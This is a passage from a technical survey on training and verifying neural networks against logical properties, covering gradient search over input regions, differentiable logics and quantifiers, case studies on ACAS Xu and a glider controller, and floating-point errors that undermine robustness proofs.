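- The postcondition gives a loss with a useful gradient.

Other properties lack one or more of these. Mixing "for all" with "there exists" causes additional problems, but the other cases are easier to separate.

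### Regions that are not balls

Some properties apply to a fixed region instead of the surroundings of each example. For these, PGD can start from random points in the region. Inputs far from every example have no label, so training cannot use the classification loss there and needs a loss built from the postcondition.

Using the same ε for every input can also be a problem when the inputs have very different ranges. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller for centimetre-scale gliders. The controller's inputs include a horizontal position that varies over 41 metres and a pitch angle that varies over less than one radian, so an ε that is small for the position can cover every possible angle. Rescaling all inputs to run from 0 to 1 solves this, and so does a box with separate bounds for each input.

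A box cannot express bounds that depend on other coordinates. The glider should follow the line y = −x, where x is its horizontal position and y its height. If "far above the line" means at least 2 metres above it, the condition is x + y ≥ 2, and no box has that shape. PGD itself can cope, because a single linear inequality a·z ≥ b has a short projection formula:

Π(z) = z + max(b − a·z, 0)·a/‖a‖²

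At x = 1 and y = −10, the sum is 11 too small, so projection adds 5.5 to each coordinate and returns x = 6.5 and y = −4.5.

If a region is the overlap of several simple sets, a program can project onto each in turn. *LogiC-Diff* (2026), which builds temporal-logic specifications into models of physical systems, tests its models with an attack that projects onto the ε-ball and onto the set of signals that satisfy the specification after each gradient step. For convex sets, repeated projections approach a point in the overlap, though not always the nearest one.

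Without a projection, the condition has to go into the loss. Fischer and colleagues did this in DL2. It can also search for inputs that meet a list of conditions, using a more elaborate gradient method than PGD. In one test, DL2 had to change an image of a nine so that a network classified it as a different digit. The change in pixel value also had to increase from left to right in some rows and from top to bottom in some columns, which adds 27 comparisons per row or column. Without these conditions, a search took 0.02 seconds. With ten rows and ten columns, it succeeded for all nine target digits, in 89 seconds on average. With all 28 rows and 28 columns, it succeeded for only one digit within the 300-second limit, although some of the failed searches may have had no solution.

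Gradient search can also fail when the input region is in separate pieces. Suppose the two-neuron network from the first section must have a positive margin wherever |x| lies between 0.6 and 1. A search that starts at −0.8 moves left to −1 and stays there, so it misses the violation at x = 1. Projection would return any small step into the gap to the edge it came from. Running a search in each piece solves this, since any start between 0.6 and 1 leads to the violation. But the number of pieces can grow quickly, since ten conditions of the form "this reading is very low or very high" describe 1,024 boxes.

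### Text

Every point near an image is also an image, apart from the rounding of pixel values, but the same isn't true of text. A language classifier receives a sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and most such lists correspond to no sentence. Flinkow and colleagues noted in 2025 that an ε-ball around an embedding may contain no other valid sentence. In that case, a proof of robustness for the ball covers only the original sentence, and any violation that PGD finds there doesn't correspond to a real sentence.

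A larger ball might contain a rewording of the sentence, but it also expands in every other direction. Suppose two wordings differ by 0.4 in one coordinate and by 0.02 in each of the others. A box with those widths contains both, but a cube centred on one of them needs sides of 0.8, which is 40 times too wide in most coordinates. The convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all the wordings, would fit even more tightly, but finding it takes a lot of computation.

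With any of these shapes, the points between sentences still don't correspond to real sentences, so someone has to find a real sentence that fails in the same way. Fischer and colleagues mention an earlier method for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which avoids this problem by searching over discrete candidates.

### Rules that training can satisfy by never applying them

The rule "if the network advises a strong left turn, its second choice must not be a strong right turn" applies to a set of inputs that depends on the weights, so the set shifts after every update and has no projection formula. A program can instead search a fixed region and treat the whole rule as the postcondition: for every input in that region, either the network does not advise a strong left turn or its second choice is not a strong right turn.

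Training can now satisfy the rule either by correcting the second choice or by stopping the network from ever advising a strong left turn. In the latter case the rule is vacuously satisfied, meaning that its premise is never true. DL2 pushes in both directions at once, as with the earlier rule about cars, trucks and dogs. It multiplies the two gaps, so the push to close each gap is proportional to the size of the other. If "strong left" led by 0.1 and the second choice had an error of 0.5, DL2 would push five times as hard against the advice as against the error.

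A satisfaction rate of 100% can result from training that makes the rule's conclusion true or its premise false, so papers that report this rate should also report how often the premise held before and after training. Treating the premise as a constant when computing the gradient removes the direct incentive to make it false, but the update can still change the premise because both parts of the rule share weights.

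*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes attacking rules that have a premise about recognisable concepts inside the network and a conclusion about its label. It argues that the resulting counterexamples should be especially useful for retraining, but leaves the experiments to future work.

The choice of logic can also leave gradient search without a gradient. Flinkow and colleagues noted in 2026 that the slope of their fuzzy implications is zero whenever the conclusion is at least as true as the premise. If the premise has a truth value of 0.3 and the conclusion 0.4, Łukasiewicz's formula gives exactly 1, and PGD has no gradient to follow even if a violation is one small step away.

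### The Segment constraint

Cheap projection is not enough to make a property trainable, as DL2's Segment constraint shows. It takes two training images x and x′ with different labels and requires the network's probabilities to change gradually along the line between them. With t between 0 and 1,

∀z: z = t·x + (1 − t)·x′ ⇒ H(p(z), t·p(x) + (1 − t)·p(x′)) < δ

Here H is the cross-entropy, which is large when two probability distributions disagree, and δ is 1.5. For example, if an input is halfway between a 3 and an 8, the network should give each digit a probability of about one half.

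The region is a line segment, and projecting a point z onto it only requires computing

t = (z − x′)·(x − x′)/‖x − x′‖²

and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. Since t is the only thing that varies, a program could even try a thousand evenly spaced values. Yet the results were poor:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfied, ordinary training | 17.58% | 21.24% |
| Constraint satisfied, DL2 | 42.19% | 53.16% |
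| Images classified correctly, ordinary training | 98.27% | 88.58% |
| Images classified correctly, DL2 | 97.60% | 87.77% |

DL2's other global constraints all reached more than 98%. Even the figures for Segment may be too high, because the constraint does not apply to pairs of images that share a label, as about one in ten random pairs do. If the test counted those same-label pairs as satisfied, DL2 raised the figure for the remaining MNIST pairs from about 8% to 36%.

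Fischer and colleagues give no explanation. A single pair can meet the threshold: if the network is certain about both images, matching the target exactly gives a cross-entropy of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, well below 1.5. One possible cause is the logical loss's low weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for the other MNIST constraints. The search also took 5 steps instead of 50, so it may have found weaker counterexamples for training.

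The constraint may also conflict with the data. The line from a 3 to an 8 can pass close to images of a 5, where the network should answer "5" rather than a mixture of 3 and 8. Fischer and colleagues excluded pairs more than 100 apart, but two MNIST images with pixels between 0 and 1 are never more than 28 apart. This condition therefore excluded no pairs unless their preprocessing, which reduced each image to 40 numbers, also increased the distances. No experiment separates these causes.

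### Boxes and the collision-avoidance property φ2

The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues turns a precondition made of constant bounds on single coordinates into a box, and a postcondition into a loss in whichever differentiable logic the user chooses. Training then follows the scheme described earlier, except that PGD searches for the largest loss in this box instead of in a ball. An existing balancing method automatically sets the weights of the logical and prediction losses.

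In theory, the framework accepts any combination of bounds joined by "and", "or" and "not". But the program stores one lower and one upper bound per coordinate, so it can only represent boxes, and "or" and "not" can produce regions that are not boxes. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) describes the same kind of search in a box, and Affeldt and colleagues state the training problem for any precondition. DL2 already allowed boxes in 2019, although its training experiments used only balls and segments.

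Flinkow and colleagues illustrate the translation with ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and a standard test case for verifiers. It consists of 45 small networks. Each takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles θ and ψ, the aircraft's own speed and the intruder's speed. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system recommends the option with the lowest score.

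Property φ2 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower. In that situation "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, because that would make it the worst option. The precondition gives this box:

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 55,947.691 ft | maximum |
| Angles θ and ψ | minimum | maximum |
| Own speed | 1,145 ft/s | maximum |
| Intruder's speed | minimum | 60 ft/s |

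Flinkow and colleagues state these conditions correctly, but their box lists 60 ft/s as the lower bound on the intruder's speed, which would include the fast intruders and exclude nearly all the slow ones. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced both the property and the verifier of that name, describes the intruder as significantly slower, so 60 ft/s must be the upper bound.

The postcondition requires at least one other option to score higher than "clear of conflict" (COC):

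COC < weak left ∨ COC < weak right ∨ COC < strong left ∨ COC < strong right

In a counterexample, COC must score at least as high as all of the other four outputs. This condition is an "and", so DL2's original search minimises a sum with a steep slope. The weight update uses the property's "or", which DL2 turns into a product with a very shallow slope, as in the earlier example of four alternatives. The 2025 framework would also search with that product, which is zero wherever the property holds.

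Flinkow and colleagues worked out φ2 only on paper, because the training data for ACAS Xu are not public. Training for it might not be desirable anyway. Reluplex decided φ2 for 36 networks and found violations in 35, but the violations later turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. However, a counterexample to another property revealed an inconsistency, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

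Reluplex took about 39 minutes on average to find each of the 35 violations. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed only 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query.

### The glider experiment

Flinkow and colleagues tested their framework on the glider instead. Their network has six inputs and two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Its output sets the position of the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. They trained for four properties:

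- Pitch down: if the glider is far above the line, the output is at least 0.187.
- Stay level: if it is close to the line at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
- Pitch up: if it is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187.
- Lipschitz: if it is close to the line, the output differs from the output at the training example by at most 0.3 times the distance between the inputs.

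In the table, "error" is the root-mean-square difference between the network's output and the target, in units of 0.0001. The other columns show how often the property held at a random point and at the point an attack found. The attack took 50 steps from each of 80 random starts.

| Property | Training | Error | Held at random point | Held under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down | ordinary | 3.6 | 96.88% | 34.38% |
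| | DL2 | 6.6 | 100% | 98.44% |
| | fuzzy logic | 6.9 | 100% | 98.44% |
| Stay level | ordinary | 3.6 | 23.44% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 10.4 | 100% | 95.31% |
| | four fuzzy logics | 10.8–11.2 | 100% | 82.81–85.94% |
| Pitch up | ordinary | 3.6 | 0% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 12.3 | 100% | 95.31% |
| | fuzzy logic | 11.6 | 100% | 92.19% |
| Lipschitz | ordinary | 3.6 | 57.81% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 18.5 | 100% | 71.88% |
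| | fuzzy logic | 21.7 | 100% | 93.75% |

Satisfaction under attack rose sharply for every property, but Flinkow and colleagues ran no verifier, so none of these figures is a proof. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a small test of 64 cases. A score of 98.44% would then mean that the attack broke the property in one of them.

The error grew by a factor of 1.8 to 6. At worst it reached 18% of the output's full range, compared with 3% after ordinary training. The increase matters because a network that always returned 0.187 would satisfy all four properties without ever steering.

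The boxes also change what the properties mean. To keep the bounds constant, Flinkow and colleagues replaced the glider's horizontal position with the training example's. For an example at x = 20, "far above the line" becomes y ≥ −18, whatever the glider's actual x. The point x = 1, y = −10 meets this condition although it is 9 metres below the line, so the property requires the glider to pitch down there. Projecting onto x + y ≥ 2 would have avoided this.

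The condition "moving fast" probably contains a misprint. It requires a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the stated range for that input is 0.97 to 3.49. As written, no input meets the condition, so every network satisfies the property vacuously. Since the ordinary network scored 0%, the experiment must have used a different condition, perhaps a limit on the other velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04.

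Kessler and colleagues tried to verify controllers for the same glider. They found that training for robustness improved the controllers, but called the gains "limited in scope and usefulness". They blamed the limits of the verification tools and the complexity of the glider's equations of motion.

### Properties that compare several inputs

Robustness fixes one input and varies another near it. Monotonicity and general Lipschitz bounds vary both, and PGD can handle this by adding variables. If f must never fall when coordinate i rises, the search varies an input x and an increase s ≥ 0, and maximises

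f(x) − f(x + s·e_i)

where e_i is the direction of coordinate i. Any positive value is a counterexample.

The margin of the two-neuron network is not monotone for inputs between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the margin at x minus the margin at x + s is 1.25 − (−1.75) = 3. As before, whether PGD finds a violation depends on where it starts. From x = 0 and s = 0.25, both points lie where the margin rises, so the search shrinks s to zero and stops. From x = 0 and s = 0.6, the second point lies where the margin falls. Small equal steps then increase both variables until x = 0.2 and s = 0.8, where the difference is 2.85.

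PGD cannot search for a single input at which the slope of f is negative. The slope of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece, so the gradient of the slope is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. Comparing f at two points avoids this problem.

A change of variables can also simplify the region. The pairs x and x′ within ε of each other form a slanted band. Writing x′ as x + d, with every coordinate of d between −ε and ε, turns the band into a box, except that x + d must also be a valid input.

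Doubling the number of variables roughly doubles the computation in each search step, but it makes proofs much harder. *Reluplex* compared two inputs by encoding two copies of the network, and could prove global robustness only for small networks. Kessler and colleagues had to write extra code to verify their Lipschitz property because neither the verifier Marabou nor the specification language Vehicle directly supported comparing several outputs of the same network.

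### Is PGD limited to robustness?

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues wrote that standard adversarial training fails to generalise beyond computer vision. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) similarly treats adversarial training as training specifically for robustness, and contrasts it with later methods that train for any chosen property. This describes most early practice well, such as the work of Mądry and colleagues, who used the classification loss to search balls around images.

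PGD itself can handle properties beyond robustness, as long as it has a loss with a usable gradient and a way to keep points in the region. In 2019, DL2 trained networks to satisfy class-similarity constraints throughout a ball, and the glider's properties are even further from robustness.

In the 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, Marabou proved the rule separating clothing from footwear for 97.4% of test cases after training with the best QLL setting, compared with 19.0% after ordinary training. That rule and the dice rules still applied to balls around known images, so they test richer postconditions but not harder input regions.

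Logical losses can also train a network without any search. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to compute distances in graphs of 15 points using only rules, for example that the distances of neighbouring points differ by at most one. Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.0895 of a network trained on the correct distances.

Certified training, which minimises a provable bound, gives stronger guarantees but currently covers fewer kinds of property. Goyal and colleagues point out that its usual form requires the outputs to stay within given bounds whenever the inputs stay within theirs.

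### Architectures that guarantee a constraint

A rule about a single input and its output can be easy to guarantee without any search. Whenever the glider's readings meet the precondition for staying level, a final step can clip the output to between 0.184 and 0.19, whatever the weights are. Robustness is harder to guarantee this way, because it also depends on the network's outputs for nearby inputs, and the final step has access to only one input and its output. The guarantee must then come from the design of the whole network, as it does with Lipschitz-limited layers. Monotonicity also needs a special design, such as allowing only non-negative weights between ReLU layers.

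Several architectures build more complicated output rules into a layer. MultiplexNet requires the rule to be written as a list of alternatives, which can become exponentially long, and Goyal and colleagues note that it cannot enforce rules that depend on the input. Flinkow and colleagues list newer designs, including the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which allows output regions made up of separate pieces.

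An output can obey a rule and still be wrong. *LogiC-Diff* found that only projecting predictions onto the allowed set was less effective against attacks than combining projection with training guided by the specification.

Goyal and colleagues' own method, DeepSaDe, accepts a wider range of rules. So that its constraint solver can set the last layer's weights, the network copies any inputs used in a rule directly to that layer, and interval arithmetic bounds the layer's other inputs. The table compares DeepSaDe with networks trained using a penalty for violations. For the penalty-trained networks, "nearby violation" is the share of cases in which Marabou found a counterexample within 0.1 of the data point, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1.

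| Task and rule | Rule satisfied on test data, penalty | Nearby violation, penalty | Performance, penalty / DeepSaDe | Training time, penalty / DeepSaDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses must not exceed income | 93.50% | 97% | error 30.5 / 38.4 | 227 s / 102,341 s |
| Refuse loans to people with a low income and no credit history | 100% | 0.2% | 80.2% / 80.0% correct | 45 s / 447 s |
| Classify Beatles songs as rock or pop | 99.97% | 42% | 82.5% / 80.1% correct | 101 s / 6,580 s |

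DeepSaDe had no violations in any of these tasks. It was about as accurate as the penalty-trained networks on the loan and music tasks, but its error on household expenses was about a quarter higher, and training took more than a day instead of four minutes.

DeepSaDe lost more accuracy on a task that required the predicted sum of four handwritten digits to exceed 10. It never broke this rule, whereas an ordinary network broke it in 12% of cases. But DeepSaDe identified all four digits correctly in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network.

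## Can "for all" and "there exists" be given a loss that works in any formula?

Nearly every property so far has its "for all" at the front, followed by a condition that a differentiable logic can turn into a loss. Some requirements put it elsewhere. An engineer might want a classifier to be confident wherever its answer is stable: if every z in the ball B(x) around an image x gets the same class as x, the network should give that class a probability above 0.9. With c for the network's answer and p for its probability,

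(∀z ∈ B(x): c(z) = c(x)) ⇒ p(x) > 0.9

Either some z in the ball must get a different class or the probability must exceed 0.9, so the "for all" has become a "there exists" inside an "or".

DL2 has no loss for this formula because it has rules for comparisons, "and" and "or", but none for quantifiers. Its training algorithm handles the "for all" separately, by searching for a counterexample to the whole formula. Ślusarz and colleagues therefore describe DL2 as lacking quantifiers in its language. Flinkow and colleagues say it has a first-order language, meaning one with variables and quantifiers, but not a first-order logic, which would also need proof rules.

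Logics with many truth values have a customary answer, which *New foundations of reasoning via real-valued first-order logics* (2022) also adopts: a quantifier takes the most extreme value. For losses, where lower means truer, this gives

∀x: the largest loss over all x

∃x: the smallest loss over all x

The rules for "for all" and "there exists" work anywhere in a formula if a program can find the exact maximum and minimum. Gradient search often can't find them, and its errors are harder to interpret when a formula contains both quantifiers.

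### "For every state there is a safe action"

This requirement alternates the quantifiers, so its loss alternates maximisation and minimisation:

∀s ∃a: Safe(s, a) becomes max_s min_a L(s, a)

Training a network with weights w adds a third level, min_w max_s min_a L_w(s, a).

Suppose a vehicle starts at a position s between −1 and 1, and a network correctly predicts that a correction a between −0.5 and 0.5 will move it to s + a. The vehicle is safe within 0.2 of the centre, so the loss is max(|s + a| − 0.2, 0). A safe correction exists for every s between −0.7 and 0.7. At s = 1 the best correction leaves the vehicle 0.5 from the centre, so the property "for all s there exists a safe a" is false and its loss is 0.3.

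Now suppose the search over states stops at s = 0.6 and the search over actions stops at a = −0.3. The loss there is 0.1, so the program reports a violation, even though the state is safe because a = −0.5 would work. It also misses the real violations beyond s = 0.7. An incomplete search over states can only make the result too low, and an incomplete search over actions can only make it too high, so when both are incomplete the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

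Counterexamples also become harder to check. For an ordinary robustness property, one run of the network confirms a counterexample. Here a counterexample is a state in which every action is unsafe:

∃s ∀a: ¬Safe(s, a)

Confirming it requires a proof that covers all actions.

The search also takes a lot of computation. If each of 50 steps over states needs its own 50-step search over actions, one training example takes 2,500 steps before a single weight update. A program that moved s and a in turn, one step each, would need less, but it would make the same moves for the much stronger requirement "there is one action that is safe in every state". The best action for that requirement is a = 0, and its loss is 0.8 instead of 0.3.

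A controller network avoids the inner search, because it chooses the action itself. If π(s) is the network's action in state s, the requirement becomes ∀s: Safe(s, π(s)), which has a single "for all". This requirement is stronger than the original, since the network may choose an unsafe action when a safe one exists, but it is usually what an engineer needs.

### Quantifiers in the Logic of Differentiable Logics

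In 2023, Ślusarz and colleagues proposed the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL), a language in which quantifiers can appear anywhere in a formula. The user chooses which differentiable logic interprets the connectives. Every variable in LDL has a declared type, such as a real number, a vector of 784 numbers or an index into that vector. Before training starts, a type checker can therefore reject a formula that refers to pixel 785 of a 784-pixel image.

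LDL treats a quantifier over a finite type, such as the 784 indices, as a long "and" or "or". For a quantifier over real numbers or vectors, it assigns the variable a probability distribution with density p. LDL uses the convention that higher values are truer, so "for all" takes a minimum. If g(x) is the value of the rest of the formula at x, and x_min is the point where g is smallest, the value of "for all" is the minimised expectation

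E_min[g(X)] = lim_(γ→0) ∫_(‖x − x_min‖ ≤ γ) p(x)·g(x) dx

"There exists" uses the same formula around the point where g is largest.

Taken literally, this definition gives every quantified formula the value zero, because the integral over a shrinking ball tends to zero for any bounded density and continuous g. Zero means "true" in DL2 and "completely false" in a fuzzy logic. The intended value is g(x_min). Dividing the integral by the probability of the ball would give this value, as long as g is continuous and every ball around x_min has positive probability.

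DL2's training is a special case of the intended definition, with PGD estimating the extreme point in the ball around each example.

One difference matters in practice. DL2 takes the ball out of the formula, but LDL can keep it there, as the precondition of an implication:

∀x: (x is within ε of x̂) ⇒ (f(x) is within δ of f(x̂))

For 784 pixels, the precondition consists of 1,568 comparisons, an upper and a lower limit for each pixel. Negating it gives the opposites of these comparisons joined by "or", which DL2 translates into a product. If pixel i has changed by dᵢ, its two factors are ε − dᵢ and ε + dᵢ, and strictly inside the ball their product is at most ε². With ε = 0.1, the whole product is at most 0.01^784, or 10^(−1568), which a computer stores as zero. The loss would then be zero throughout the ball, regardless of the network's output. (The formula that Ślusarz and colleagues print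 for this example leaves out the negation.) Even a language with proper quantifiers therefore needs a compiler that identifies the region and passes it to the search separately.

Ślusarz and colleagues proved that DL2, Gödel's logic and product logic are sound in LDL, meaning that any formula with the value "true" is provable in a standard proof system. This guarantee assumes that the extremes are exact, but their experiments, on a two-layer network for MNIST digits, sampled points at random instead of searching for the extreme. They left better search methods to future work. Random points rarely expose violations of robustness, so these experiments don't show how well LDL's quantifiers would work in training.

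### When "for all" and "and" do not commute

In ordinary logic, "for all x, A and B" means the same as "for all x, A, and for all x, B". A loss should ideally respect this, because compilers rearrange formulas. DL2's does not. Let A have loss x and B have loss 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1. DL2 adds the two:

- For "A and B", the loss is x + (1 − x) = 1 at every x, so the worst case is 1.
- Separately, the worst case of A is 1, at x = 1, and the worst case of B is 1, at x = 0. Their sum is 2.

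If "and" takes the maximum instead, both versions give 1. The two versions always agree under this rule, since each equals the largest loss that either part reaches anywhere.

The difference affects the search as well as the total. DL2's joint loss is 1 everywhere, so its slope is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. The separate losses have slopes of 1 and −1, so PGD finds both worst cases. A network can therefore train differently under two equivalent versions of a requirement, even though DL2's loss is zero for both whenever the requirement holds.

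Of the six logics that Ślusarz and colleagues compared, only Gödel's, where the loss of "A and B" is the larger of the two losses, commutes with the quantifiers. This maximum is hard to avoid when "for all" takes the worst-case loss over a region. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, joining a statement to a fully true one with "and" leaves its loss unchanged. Suppose A has loss u in one part of the region, B has loss v in a separate part, and each is fully true elsewhere. The worst-case loss of "A and B" is then the larger of u and v. If "for all" commutes with "and", combining u with v must give that same number, so "and" must be the maximum.

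This argument doesn't apply to the 2020 version of STL, because a true statement can change the value of its "and". But that "and" still doesn't commute with taking the minimum over inputs. Suppose two parts have values 1 and 2 at one input and 2 and 1 at another, where higher is truer. With ν = 1, combining the parts at each input gives about 1.27 both times, so the minimum is about 1.27. Taking each part's minimum first gives 1 and 1, which combine to 1.

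QLL comes close. In the example with x and 1 − x, its two results at p = 5 are about 1.001 and 1.139. For two parts, the difference is at most log(2)/p, so it shrinks to zero as p grows and QLL's "and" approaches the maximum.

The maximum brings back the shadowing problem because only the worst part gets a gradient. Optimizing a requirement on 784 coordinates might therefore improve only one coordinate at a time. DL2's sum gives every failing part a gradient.

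A compiler can rearrange formulas safely by giving the variables different names. "For all x, A(x), and for all y, B(y)" becomes "for all x and y, A(x) and B(y)". In the example, the worst case of x + (1 − y) is 2, which equals the sum of the separate worst cases. This works for any continuous "and" whose loss never falls when the loss of one of its parts rises. STL's 2020 formula doesn't meet that condition. Searching over x and y together also doubles the number of variables.

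### Soft quantifiers

The other way to restore agreement is to change the quantifier. Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, replaces the extreme with a weighted kind of average. For losses L(x) and a probability distribution over x,

∀ᵖx: (1/p)·log ∫ e^(p·L(x)) dx

∃ᵖx: −(1/p)·log ∫ e^(−p·L(x)) dx

where dx stands for integration over that distribution. A larger p gives the highest losses more weight in "for all" and the lowest losses more weight in "there exists". As p approaches infinity, the formulas approach the maximum and minimum, ignoring sets of inputs with probability zero. For a continuous loss on a region where every small ball has positive probability, nothing relevant is lost.

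This "for all" commutes exactly with QLL's "and" at the same p, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. For x and 1 − x with p = 5 and a uniform distribution, both orders give about 0.815. Every input also contributes at least slightly to the gradient.

But the soft value is no longer the worst case, and it can have the wrong sign. For example, the property "the margin is at least zero" fails for the two-neuron network on the interval from −1 to 1. With the negative of the margin as the loss, the true worst case is 1.75. The soft value is −0.25 at p = 1, so the property would count as true. It rises to 0.21 at p = 2, 0.93 at p = 5 and 1.62 at p = 50.

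A small failing region needs a larger p, but not a huge one. If the loss is 1 in a millionth of the region and −1 elsewhere, the soft value becomes positive once p exceeds about 13.8. Computing the integral is harder. The soft quantifier solves the algebraic problem, but a program still has to find the violations. If it estimates the integral from 1,000 random points, it will miss the failing region 99.9% of the time and report −1.

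Capucci arrived at these formulas while looking for the logical meaning of softmax. The statement "x* scores at least as high as every x" defines argmax. Replacing its "for all" with the soft version at p = 1 gives softmax, up to a constant factor that depends on how one measures the set of inputs.

The proposal lacks a system of proof rules. Capucci tried to define how strongly one statement implies another, but the definition broke the basic rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A second attempt, with a more elaborate algebraic structure, also failed. A later talk by Capucci (2025), *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic*, was to sketch a different construction for first-order quantitative linear logic, according to its abstract.

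The formal work of 2026 still doesn't solve this problem. Affeldt and colleagues used the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) to verify proof rules for DL2 and for the limiting version of STL, but their language has no quantifiers over real-valued inputs. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* proves that QLL's loss at a given input corresponds exactly to a degree of provability. But PGD still chooses that input outside the logic, so the theorem doesn't rule out a worse input elsewhere in the ball.

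The same paper names first-order QLL, with both soft and hard quantifiers, as the next step. Ordinary property-driven training already uses both kinds. It averages over the training examples, which is Capucci's "for all" as p approaches zero, and takes the worst case within each ball. QLL still lacks a rigorous bound on constraint satisfaction, and Flinkow and colleagues suggest that a first-order extension may be necessary to get one.

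### Which quantifiers verifiers accept

Verifiers don't need soft quantifiers, but they accept fewer formulas than LDL can express. In a standard query, the verifier checks whether some input meets a list of conditions, so a property is suitable if a compiler can reduce it to such queries.

| Property | Question for the verifier | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x: A(x) | Is there an x where A fails? | Yes; "no" proves the property |
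| ∃x: A(x) | Is there an x where A holds? | Yes; "yes" proves the property |
| ∀x ∀y: A(x, y) | Is there a pair where A fails? | Yes, if the verifier can handle both inputs at once |
| (∀x: A(x)) ∧ (∃y: B(y)) | One question for each part | Yes |
| ∀x, and some j from a finite list: A(x, j) | Is there an x where A fails for every j? | Yes; the list becomes an "and" |
| ∀x ∃y: A(x, y), with y continuous | Is there an x where A fails for every y? | No; a "for all" remains inside |

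The collision-avoidance property φ2 has the finite-list form, with four options in the list.

A continuous "there exists" sometimes yields to a division of the states into pieces, with one action for each piece. In the vehicle example, four actions are enough for all states from −0.7 to 0.7:

| States | Correction |
|---|---|
| −0.7 to −0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.5 |

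A verifier can check each row as an ordinary "for all" statement. Four proofs establish that each of these states has a safe action. But if a row fails, a different action or a finer division might still succeed.

### One specification for training and verification

Engineers usually write a requirement separately for the training program, the verifier and any larger proof about the system, and trust that the versions mean the same thing. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language that replaces these versions with a single specification. Its compiler generates a training loss, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for the proof assistant Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes export to other proof assistants as well.

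One of Daggitt and colleagues' examples is a controller that keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind. It receives the current position reading x and the previous reading y, both in metres from the centre of the road, and returns a change in velocity v. The specification requires

∀x, y: |x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |v + 2x − y| < 1.25

The network receives z₁ = (x + 4)/8 and z₂ = (y + 4)/8 rather than x and y in metres, so the compiler must rewrite the condition in terms of z₁ and z₂. The limits become 0.09375 ≤ z₁, z₂ ≤ 0.90625. The quantity v + 2x − y becomes v + 16z₁ − 8z₂ − 4, and a counterexample must make it at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. A compiler can send these two cases to the verifier as separate queries. If neither has a solution, the property holds.

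This rewriting takes more work for images. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) notes that VNN-LIB, the standard query format at the time, allowed variables only for a network's inputs and outputs, while even toy specifications contain very many variables. The paper's algorithm, part of Vehicle, translates quantifiers, changes of variables and several uses of the same network into this format.

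Vehicle cannot remove the verifiers' limits. It reports an error if a specification alternates quantifiers over continuous variables or contains non-linear constraints that the verifier doesn't support. A shared specification also doesn't guarantee that the training loss and the verifier will agree. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* covers the finite quantifiers over pixels and classes in a Vehicle specification of robustness for MNIST, but not the quantifier over all perturbations of an image. In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues trained the networks with a separate PyTorch program and used Vehicle only to verify them.

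## What does a proof of robustness leave unproved?

A proof shows that one formula holds for one mathematical function. Anyone who relies on it must also trust that the computer evaluates that function, that the verifier worked correctly, that the formula covers the inputs the system receives in use, and that the formula captures what people want from the system.

### Rounding and the order of operations

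Most networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. The number 2^24 + 1 needs 25 digits, so it rounds to 2^24. Computed from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore gives 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

Many proofs assume exact real numbers, which is risky when the proved margin is smaller than the rounding error. For the two-neuron network with ε = 0.7, the smallest margin is 0.05, which is safe. With ε = 0.70833333, the network is still robust, but the smallest margin is 0.00000002. The last step of the calculation subtracts two numbers near 1.35, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.00000012 apart. The computed margin is therefore zero, negative or at least six times too large.

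Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases systematically. They dimmed test images until MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, could only just prove them robust. They then took a nearly misclassified point in the ball and added tiny random changes, keeping those that lowered the margin. They tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five ways of computing the same convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an image inside the ball that the running network put in a different class, although the verifier had ruled this out. The Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

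Jia and Rinard had deliberately adjusted these images to lie at the very edge of what the verifier could prove. CROWN has looser bounds, which gave some protection. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones. However, Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN too when they could also choose the network's weights.

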